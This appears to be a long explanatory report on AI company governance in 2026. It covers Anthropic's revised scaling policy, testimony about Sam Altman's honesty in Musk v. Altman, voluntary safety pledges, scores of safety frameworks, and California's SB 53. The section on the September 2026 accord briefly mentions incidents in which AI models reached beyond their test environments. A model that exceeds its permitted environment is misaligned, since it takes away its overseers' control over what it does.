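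Karnofsky also argued that the higher thresholds made honest assessment harder inside the company, because declaring that a model had crossed one could have forced Anthropic to stop work, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not that capable or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgments, but he expected the pressure to grow, since its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years.

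On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. Under its policy, a model that could would require a written case that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this ability was increasingly difficult and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later, it revised the policy and replaced that threshold with a higher one. Karnofsky's defenders can read this as proof that the old system was putting pressure on the company's assessments. Critics can reply that Anthropic removed the requirement just as it was about to apply. Both readings fit the dates, although Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and crossing the old threshold would not have triggered an automatic pause.

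### A promise its maker can rewrite

Critics mainly object that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he added that employees had contrasted the policy with the vaguer assurances about the frontier and told him to hold the company to it.

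His account of those conversations relies on memory, but written evidence also shows how staff described the policy. Thezvi reproduced comments in which Hubinger rebuked a critic who thought the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger quoted the text, in which the company committed to pausing development or delaying releases if its safety procedures fell behind. Hubinger has since replied that he was defending the clarity of the conditions and never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. That is a fair reading of his words, but a reader who saw an employee defend the commitment so firmly could easily have concluded that the company meant to keep it.

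Karnofsky accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself to a unilateral pause, "and Anthropic is responsible for that." He guessed that there was at least some truth in the complaint that people had relied on the promise, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made important decisions because of it. Such details would matter more to a court considering promissory estoppel than to outsiders deciding whether to believe the company's next commitment.

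Bloom saw the RSP as the second disappointment. Employees had first reassured him that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and when that no longer held, they pointed to the RSP. The evidence for the second complaint is much better because anyone can compare the RSP's texts, while people disagree about whether Amodei promised anything at all about the frontier. The dispute over the RSP is about how firm the promise was and whether Anthropic had good reason to drop it.

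Defenders of the revision say critics should compare it with the realistic alternatives. GovAI described three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the danger its own model added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more information instead. GovAI first reacted negatively but came to prefer the third option, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

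Several critics agree that keeping an unworkable promise would have been worse. Thezvi wrote that breaking the commitments openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. Habryka thought that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy but should never have published it, and that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. These positions are consistent because a company can be right to change a promise and still deserve less trust for having made it.

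The argument that a lone pause would not reduce risk is strongest if a careless rival is only weeks behind and would gain customers and researchers from Anthropic's absence. It is weaker if a pause by a leading company would alarm governments enough to make them act. GovAI thought a pause could have been a credible signal of this kind, and that a Risk Report admitting to a high level of danger would attract far less attention. Karnofsky expected people to dismiss a pause as crying wolf because the evidence was so ambiguous, and nobody has tested either prediction.

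Every developer can also use this reasoning. If each one continues because the others will, they can all be sincere and still produce the race they say they fear. One commenter on LessWrong objected that a company that matches its reckless rivals' speed is no longer the cautious one. Anthropic answers that it will be more open about the risks and keep pressing for regulation, which might bind everyone. GovAI agreed with the logic but thought the company's advocacy fell short of what that logic required.

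The people who argued for the revision also stood to gain from it. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, and a pause could have cost the company's owners a lot of money. These interests are a reason to check his factual claims, especially those about pressure on risk assessments, which outsiders cannot observe, but they do not refute his argument about rivals, which GovAI largely accepted.

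Anthropic's reasons do not explain everything it left out of the new policy. Competition may justify refusing to promise a long pause, but it has little bearing on internal procedures that take only days. GovAI suggested minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's safety goals, and required board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. Even before the revision, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's policy only 34% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, though this was the highest score among the twelve companies they assessed.

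A board approval rule would still let Anthropic keep up with its rivals, since the directors could approve a release the same day. But they would have to see the evidence first and go on record with their decision. The board could adopt such a rule by majority vote, and the Trust's appointees hold a majority.

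## Sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, spring 2026

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Jurors heard sworn testimony from several people who disagreed about what Altman had told them at OpenAI. People who disagree about what Anthropic's leaders promised have mostly argued in online posts instead.

### What Musk asked the court to decide

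Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had accepted the money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that made them rich. The trial covered claims of breach of charitable trust, which means using charitable gifts for another purpose, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also sued Microsoft because he believed its investments had helped OpenAI commit the breach. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reported that Musk wanted the defendants to hand over up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to unwind the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

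Musk had no written contract. At a 2025 hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that tens of millions of dollars was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake," according to Value the Markets' *Judge says Elon Musk's claims of harm from OpenAI are a 'stretch'*. Musk's lawyer replied that the relationship between Musk and Altman had been "built on trust." The judge later refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because whether a charitable trust had ever existed "remains a toss-up," according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she sent the claim to trial in January 2026.

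Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, according to an April 25 Fortune headline cited by AI Law Wiki. To prove fraud, he would normally have had to show that a defendant knowingly deceived him. With those claims gone, the court could decide the case without ruling on whether Altman had lied to anyone.

Jurors heard a great deal about Altman's honesty. Because little was in writing, much depended on whose memory of OpenAI's early years they trusted. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks of testimony and quoted the judge's remark that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe." Musk also argued that he was responding to the same deceptive conduct that OpenAI's directors had noticed when they fired Altman. A magistrate judge had already ruled that the firing was relevant, and OpenAI's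 lawyer, Sarah Eddy, relied on that ruling when she questioned Ilya Sutskever about the firing in his deposition.

On March 25, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided two motions about evidence. OpenAI did not try to exclude evidence of Altman's firing in either motion. One motion concerned Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. She let Russell testify about the risks of AI and companies' incentives to pursue it, although he had no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, partly because he supported it with other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction.

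The second motion concerned news reports. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article about the firing, which relied on people who might never testify, because no witness at the trial had written it. She excluded Tasha McCauley's answers to questions that quoted the article for the same reason. But she allowed lawyers to use Helen Toner's answers about an *Economist* article that Toner and McCauley, both former directors, had written.

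*Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred witnesses from the courtroom until they had testified, which makes it harder for them to adjust their accounts to match. Lawyers had to publish each day's exhibits by 3 p.m., and from May 4 the court streamed the audio to the public. This weakened the rule, because witnesses waiting to testify could follow the trial from home. But Mira Murati, Toner and McCauley had recorded their testimony before the trial, so nothing said there could have influenced it.

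### The GPT-4 Turbo conversation

The most specific testimony about Altman's honesty on safety came from Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. It concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the review panel that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered, "No."

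Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. She testified that there was "misalignment" between the two men, whose accounts "were not the same thing." To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

Sutskever included the episode in his memo to the independent directors and, in the section heading, accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it. In his deposition, he said he did not know whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but realized in hindsight that his knowledge was secondhand.

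According to Business Insider's report, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department had approved skipping a review before GPT-4 Turbo's launch in India. This does not match the known test in India, which involved an earlier version of GPT-4 and began about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out. Either McCauley or the reporter may have confused the India test with a separate episode involving GPT-4 Turbo.

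Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury another version. According to Piedmont Exedra, he asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman made the false statement but contradicts the claim that the model was released without a review. If she is right, she did not rely on Altman's statement, so it did not cause OpenAI to skip the review.

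Kwon has given no known public account of what he told either of them. At the trial, Altman reportedly gave only general answers about his honesty and said nothing specific about this conversation.

| Person | Account of the episode | Firsthand knowledge | Surviving record | Sworn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Altman said the legal department had found a review unnecessary; Kwon's account differed; she sent the model to the DSB | What Altman and Kwon each told her, and what she did next | Screenshots she gave Sutskever | Yes |
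| Ilya Sutskever | Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion | Only what Murati told and showed him | His memo to the directors | Yes, but he swore that his knowledge was secondhand |
| Tasha McCauley | Altman misreported the legal department's view before a launch in India | Probably none of the original conversation | Sutskever's memo, which she received | Yes |
| Jason Kwon | None known in his own words | What he told Altman and Murati | Any messages he exchanged with them | No known testimony |
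| Sam Altman | General denials of dishonesty | What the legal department told him and what he told Murati | Any messages with the legal department | Yes, but with no known specific answer |

Murati is the only person in the table who has described both Altman's and Kwon's statements from her own knowledge. But she did not hear what Kwon, or anyone else in the legal department, had told Altman. She inferred from Kwon's answer to her that Altman's statement was untrue. Peters wrote that Murati testified Altman "lied to her," which goes a little further than her quoted answer, since Altman may have believed what he said.

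Sutskever's memo shows that Murati was making this complaint in 2023, before Musk sued, so she did not invent it for the trial. Sutskever was repeating what she had told him, so the memo does not independently corroborate her complaint. McCauley had read the same memo.

It is therefore well established that Murati believed in 2023 that Altman had misreported the legal department's view, that she based this on a conversation with Kwon, and that she repeated it under oath. Her statement that the DSB reviewed the model is also credible, because she arranged the review herself and anyone with access to the panel's records could disprove a false claim. It is still unknown exactly what was said in either conversation, or whether Altman knew he was wrong.

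Altman could have been honestly mistaken in several ways. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was still general counsel at the time, and Sutskever did not remember. If Kwon had already changed jobs, Altman might have been repeating a different lawyer's opinion. Kwon might also have made a tentative remark that Altman took as a decision. The review rules also left room for doubt, because OpenAI and Microsoft had tied reviews to agreed levels of capability, and someone could have thought that a variant of an approved model did not reach a new level.

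Altman probably misreported the legal department's view. Kwon was a senior OpenAI executive at the time of the trial, so the company had an obvious reason to present his account if it supported Altman. No account from him is known, which counts slightly against Altman, but OpenAI's lawyers had only 24 hours for their case and may not have wanted to use them on an episode with little connection to Musk's donations. Kwon's account, or the messages between him and Altman, could probably show whether Altman lied.

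### Two directors, a safety researcher and a paid expert

Toner and McCauley explained in their video testimony why they had stopped trusting Altman. Toner described a pattern of behavior, and McCauley said the board's worries included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. She said Altman's behavior had led to "crisis events" every few months and that other people at the company were "copying" his dishonesty.

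McCauley had firsthand knowledge of what Altman had told the board. She was less able to judge the culture inside the company because she was a part-time director. Sutskever testified that he saw her at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings. Her claim that dishonesty had spread to others probably depended on what executives told her, and those executives were in conflict with Altman.

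Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the company came to focus less on research and more on products. OpenAI dissolved her team, which was preparing for the effects of very advanced AI, and about half its members left instead of taking other jobs at the company. Campbell left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

Some of Campbell's answers under cross-examination helped OpenAI. TechCrunch reported that she accepted that the company probably needed significant funding to build AGI, though she added that building a superintelligent model without proper safety measures would not fit its mission. She also said that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return, she explained, because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which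 she thought would care even less about safety. Her explanation is a reason not to treat the letter's 750 or so signatures as votes of confidence in Altman, as OpenAI's lawyers invited the jury to do when they pointed out how many employees had signed.

Campbell's testimony supports the view that OpenAI's priorities changed, but it has little bearing on Altman's honesty, because a chief executive can openly decide to put products first.

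Schizer had no firsthand knowledge of the events. Molo described what he believed the evidence would prove and asked whether a well-run nonprofit would accept it. Schizer answered that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described regarding GPT-4 Turbo, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

Schizer's point about safe models is sound, because a board that punishes false reports about safety checks only when a model does damage will find out too late which reports it can trust. But his answer does not make Molo's version of events more likely. Schizer estimated that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000 so far.

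Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson challenged Schizer's expertise because Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need that knowledge to judge what a nonprofit's directors should do. Jackson then pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford to pursue. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had even more money if the board had done its job. He did not address in either answer whether the directors had received accurate information about safety.

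### Altman's answers

Altman testified on May 12. Molo first asked him whether he was completely trustworthy. The Mendocino Voice reported that he paused and answered, "I think so," while Ruwitch, in the same room, reported "I believe so." The difference is trivial, and the court's transcript can settle it, but it helps explain why people disagree about a 2023 conversation that nobody transcribed.

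When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." He acknowledged that he had heard business associates call him a liar. Asked whether he had misled people in business, he first described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo objected that this did not answer the question, Altman said, "I do not think so," according to DW.

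Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. This denial carries little weight, because he could not rebut particular accusations without knowing what they were. Molo's question was also very broad. If Molo had asked only what the legal department said about GPT-4 Turbo, who said it and when, Altman would have had to give an account that lawyers could check or admit that he did not remember.

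Molo cited comments by eight witnesses, including Musk, about Altman misleading or lying to people, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The eight were not independent. Sutskever took much of his evidence from Murati, and the directors relied heavily on both of them. Repeating one executive's complaint adds much less evidence than a separate observation would. However, the witnesses did have some separate experiences, such as the directors' surprise at the launch of ChatGPT, which make it harder to attribute all the criticism to a single feud.

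Molo had better evidence on points where a record existed. In 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he did not mention an indirect interest through another company he had invested in. His statement may have been accurate if "equity" meant shares he held himself, but a senator who wanted to know if he stood to gain from OpenAI's success would have wanted to hear about the indirect interest. Molo also showed Altman a 2017 message in which Brockman and Sutskever told him they had not trusted his judgments during negotiations over the company's structure.

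Court documents also showed that Altman had billions of dollars of investments in companies that worked with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* names the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion. Altman said that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had withdrawn from decisions where appropriate. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had sent a note listing his conflicts before the board updated its policy. The note was written at the time, so it is better evidence than a general assurance that he was open. But Taylor joined the board after Altman was fired, so he could not vouch for what Altman had disclosed to the directors who removed him.

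Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in "all of my direct experiences with him." His testimony is evidence that Altman did not deceive everyone, but none of the former directors had claimed that he did.

OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's team had resorted to "character assassination" because it lacked evidence for its claims. Altman's lawyers also complained in a brief that Molo had used the cross-examination for "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations," according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. They had a point about relevance, because even if Altman had misled Murati in 2023, that would not show he had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit years earlier.

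Altman testified that neither he nor the other founders had promised Musk they would never create a for-profit subsidiary. He said Musk had been willing to accept one if he controlled it, and had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million when he didn't get his way. Musk had credibility problems too. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed questions about xAI, which competes with OpenAI, because Musk's financial incentives were at issue.

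Molo also asked Altman, who was chief executive of both the nonprofit foundation and the company it oversees, whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while, then replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." The foundation's board could still dismiss him, but most of its members also sat on the company's board.

### The claims came too late

In his closing argument, Molo told the jury that Altman's credibility was directly at issue. "If you don't believe him, they cannot win," he said. He was wrong, because OpenAI's lawyers also argued, as a separate defense, that Musk had waited too long to sue.

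Statutes of limitations gave Musk two to three years to bring his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The period generally begins when a person discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk sued in 2024, so with a three-year limit he was too late if he had known enough to sue before 2021. He maintained that he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture.

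OpenAI could point out that by 2019 it had already set up its for-profit subsidiary and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Altman testified that he had kept Musk informed of OpenAI's plans until Musk started a competing company. OpenAI's lawyers also used messages to show that Shivon Zilis, then a director, had kept Musk up to date after he left the board.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion. She adopted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

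Because the jury found Musk's lawsuit late, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him, whether a charitable trust had existed, or who had told the truth about GPT-4 Turbo and the other incidents behind Altman's firing. Jurors could have reached their verdict from public announcements and Musk's own messages, whether or not they believed Altman. The verdict is therefore not a finding that Altman was honest. Nor can his critics fairly call it a technicality that spared him from a finding of dishonesty, because the court might not have made one anyway after Musk dropped his fraud claims.

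According to Reuters, the verdict could be difficult to appeal. The date by which someone should have discovered a wrong is largely a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial court's factual findings. As of early December 2026, no appeal is known to have changed the result. Even a successful appeal would mainly revive Musk's claims about OpenAI's structure, and a second trial could also end without a ruling on Altman's candor.

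The testimony had consequences that did not depend on a ruling. Before the verdict, Tech Brew reported that allegations discussed at the trial had prompted an inquiry by the House Oversight Committee, and that Republican attorneys general wanted the US securities regulator to review Altman's investments. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer, told Reuters that the verdict had removed the largest legal threat to an OpenAI stock market listing, but that investors would now use the trial record to judge Altman's credibility for themselves.

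### How much sworn testimony can recover

The lawsuit made public documents that Murati and Sutskever had never meant to publish. Murati had titled her 2022 criticism of Altman "Feedback from Mira to Sam (only Sam had access to this)." Sutskever had sent his memo by disappearing email, but a copy survived and became an exhibit. WilmerHale may have seen both during its private review, but OpenAI published neither with the review's findings.

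Compelled disclosure has gaps, because lawyers have to know what to ask for. At Sutskever's deposition, Molo complained that he had not received the separate memo criticizing Brockman, which Sutskever had written almost two years earlier. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had known about the memo for some time and had never requested it. There may also be no record to disclose, for example if Altman spoke to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo in person.

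An oath puts the most pressure on a witness who must answer a narrow question. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that lawyers asked Murati whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, and she answered, "Not always." She had signed the letter calling for his return and criticized the board for firing him, so she was not simply taking the directors' side. Perjury law has much less effect on broad answers such as Altman's "I do not think so," because a prosecutor would have to prove that he knew the answer was false. It also does not prevent honest errors of memory.

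Cross-examination was the most useful part of the testimony for judging the old board's case. With a few questions, Eddy exposed how much of Sutskever's memo was secondhand. But each side's lawyers look for answers that help their client, so Eddy had no reason to ask for further examples of dishonesty, or Molo to explore whether Altman had misunderstood Kwon.

At his deposition, Sutskever could not say for certain which director had asked him for the memo or whether he had shown Murati the final version. Such gaps are ordinary after two years, and they matter most for conversations that left no record. A witness who has read the press coverage and talked to lawyers may also remember the published account of an event better than the event.

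Almost every witness had something at stake. Murati runs a company that competes with OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Sutskever's stake had grown in value since he left, but his lawyer told him not to give a figure. That stake makes Sutskever's criticism of Altman more believable, because damaging OpenAI's chief executive could cost him money.

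OpenAI's directors could have investigated the GPT-4 Turbo episode far more easily in 2023 than Musk's lawyers could in 2026. A director could have asked Kwon what he had told Altman and requested the DSB's file on the model. Requesting the file would not have revealed any plan to fire Altman.

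## Public pledges and the laws that can enforce them, 2023 to 2026

Anyone can read what AI companies have promised in public, but enforcing those promises is harder. Developers made voluntary joint pledges to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Since January 2026, however, California has been able to fine large developers that break their own published safety policies.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

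In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish a report on the abilities, limits and risks of each significant new model they released to the public. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covering the same matters took effect.

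Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and several others joined them later. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below limits that the company itself would set. (Anthropic, one of the signatories, dropped most of its own promise to pause in February 2026.)

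Stelling and colleagues found that twelve companies had kept the promise to publish. They listed six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The pledge gave no government the power to penalize the six.

### Two late reports

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft framework ready for Paris. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date and published the final text in August 2025. The draft had specified levels of ability that would count as dangerous, but xAI removed them from the final version. In July, between the two versions, it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a broken commitment, since xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. They also note that Grok 4's abilities on cybersecurity tests exceeded the levels in the draft.

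Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, came closest to replying. According to TechCrunch, he wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. He may well have been right, but xAI had not published the results, so the public had to take his word for it, much as a director does when a chief executive reports that a safety panel has approved a model. xAI published a model card in August. Removing the thresholds did more lasting damage than the delay, because outsiders could no longer hold the company to them.

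Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it planned to publish a card once the model was generally available. Critics thought the first card lacked important details. That August, *TIME* reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

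Google's defense depends on an experimental release not counting as a full release. The 2023 pledge covered significant public releases, and Google opened the model to users of its free service within days of the launch. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India raised the same problem, since a company that calls a launch a trial can postpone the safety documentation until after the public has the model. Google did publish its documentation, though, and its delay was much shorter than xAI's.

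Neither company paid a fine or withdrew its model. Public criticism may have led them to publish the documents sooner, but it could not make either company publish before launch, when the information would have been most useful.

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to do

Stelling, Murray and their coauthors, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the contents of the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions, with each of these four areas weighted equally. Scores ran from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. A company that wrote "we may consider" a measure scored lower than one that wrote "we will."

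| Company | Overall score | Score for risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, had one of the lowest overall scores but did better than Google DeepMind on governance. The governance results matter most to directors because they cover who makes decisions, who checks them and what the board oversees. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Seven of the twelve companies also scored 0% for internal audit, which means staff who independently check whether the company follows its own procedures. If a framework provides for neither, it gives directors no obvious source of information except the managers who run the tests and want to release the model.

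Solutions to these gaps are already known. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks on each point would score 75% for governance. It would score only 39% for risk analysis, where developers may still have to invent some of the methods.

The scores measure companies' documents, not their conduct. A company with careful private practices and a short framework would score badly, while one that promised an outside audit and then hired a weak auditor could score well. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean the company does a third of what safety requires. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

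### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Audits and board oversight were central to the next pledge. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects part of the text to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments.

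The signatories agreed to four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes. Each company should have "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both while it trains them and once they are in use. An internal team should make sure these controls are "operating as intended," and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" should assess the same thing. An "independent committee of the board of directors" should oversee the work and receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

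The fourth layer addresses the main weakness of board oversight at these companies by letting directors compare an outside auditor's report with what the chief executive has told them. The committee should also make sure that the company fixes any problems. That instruction is less specific than OpenAI's undertaking to California's attorney general, which gives its Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release.

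The accord that Trump called "morally binding" created no new regulatory requirements. The White House also announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quoted a description of the accord as "almost like a constitution," but citizens can go to court over a breach of the US Constitution. The accord itself gives nobody grounds to fine a company that never hires an auditor, though the company risks embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

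If a developer told its customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had, regulators could treat that statement as deception even though they could not enforce the original pledge. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for deceiving consumers. Asked about misuse of the models, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with it. Duball noticed that he left out the commission, but the omission does not take away its powers.

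The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

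The promise about boards is the weakest of these. The White House says the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on December 31 and hold its committee meeting four weeks later, before the auditor had found anything, which would again leave the directors relying mainly on management.

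Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole over who audits the auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit if companies had to use accredited firms. Her concern is still reasonable, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one that asks few questions.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which would make them an informal standards body for the industry. They have the technical knowledge to do this, but their own auditors would be judging them against standards they had set themselves. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord "is a start." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

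### What California requires

California had already passed a law that gives some pledges legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the White House signing. The law, whose official text is reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), added sections to the state's business and labor codes and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the definition even if it is dangerous. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

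*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must also cover security, outside assessments, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models. The state leaves the choice of danger levels and safeguards to the developer. The developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

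Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects an executive who honestly misreads a test result but not one who invents an approval. It is uncertain whether a chief executive's private assurance to the company's directors would count as a statement by the company. If it did, a false report to the board about a safety review could break the law even if the public never heard it.

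Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty. People who say a model harmed them must rely on other laws. For example, Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face breach accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud statute.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, according to a copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley Austin. So officials may learn of a failure long before investors or the public do.

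### A reporting channel that reaches directors

SB 53 also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must update the reporting employee every month on its investigation and response. Under the labor code provision reproduced by FindLaw, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly.

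Under SB 53, if a safety employee reported a missed review, such as the one before Microsoft's test in India, the report would have to reach the directors. OpenAI's directors had no similar guarantee in 2022. The law also protects the employee from retaliation. A developer that breaks its own framework breaks California law, so an employee can report the breach as a legal violation without showing that a catastrophe was likely.

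Under an exception described in Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company does not have to share a report of wrongdoing with the officer or director it accuses. A complaint about a chief executive would still have to go to the other directors. This partly fills a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no special rule for such complaints.

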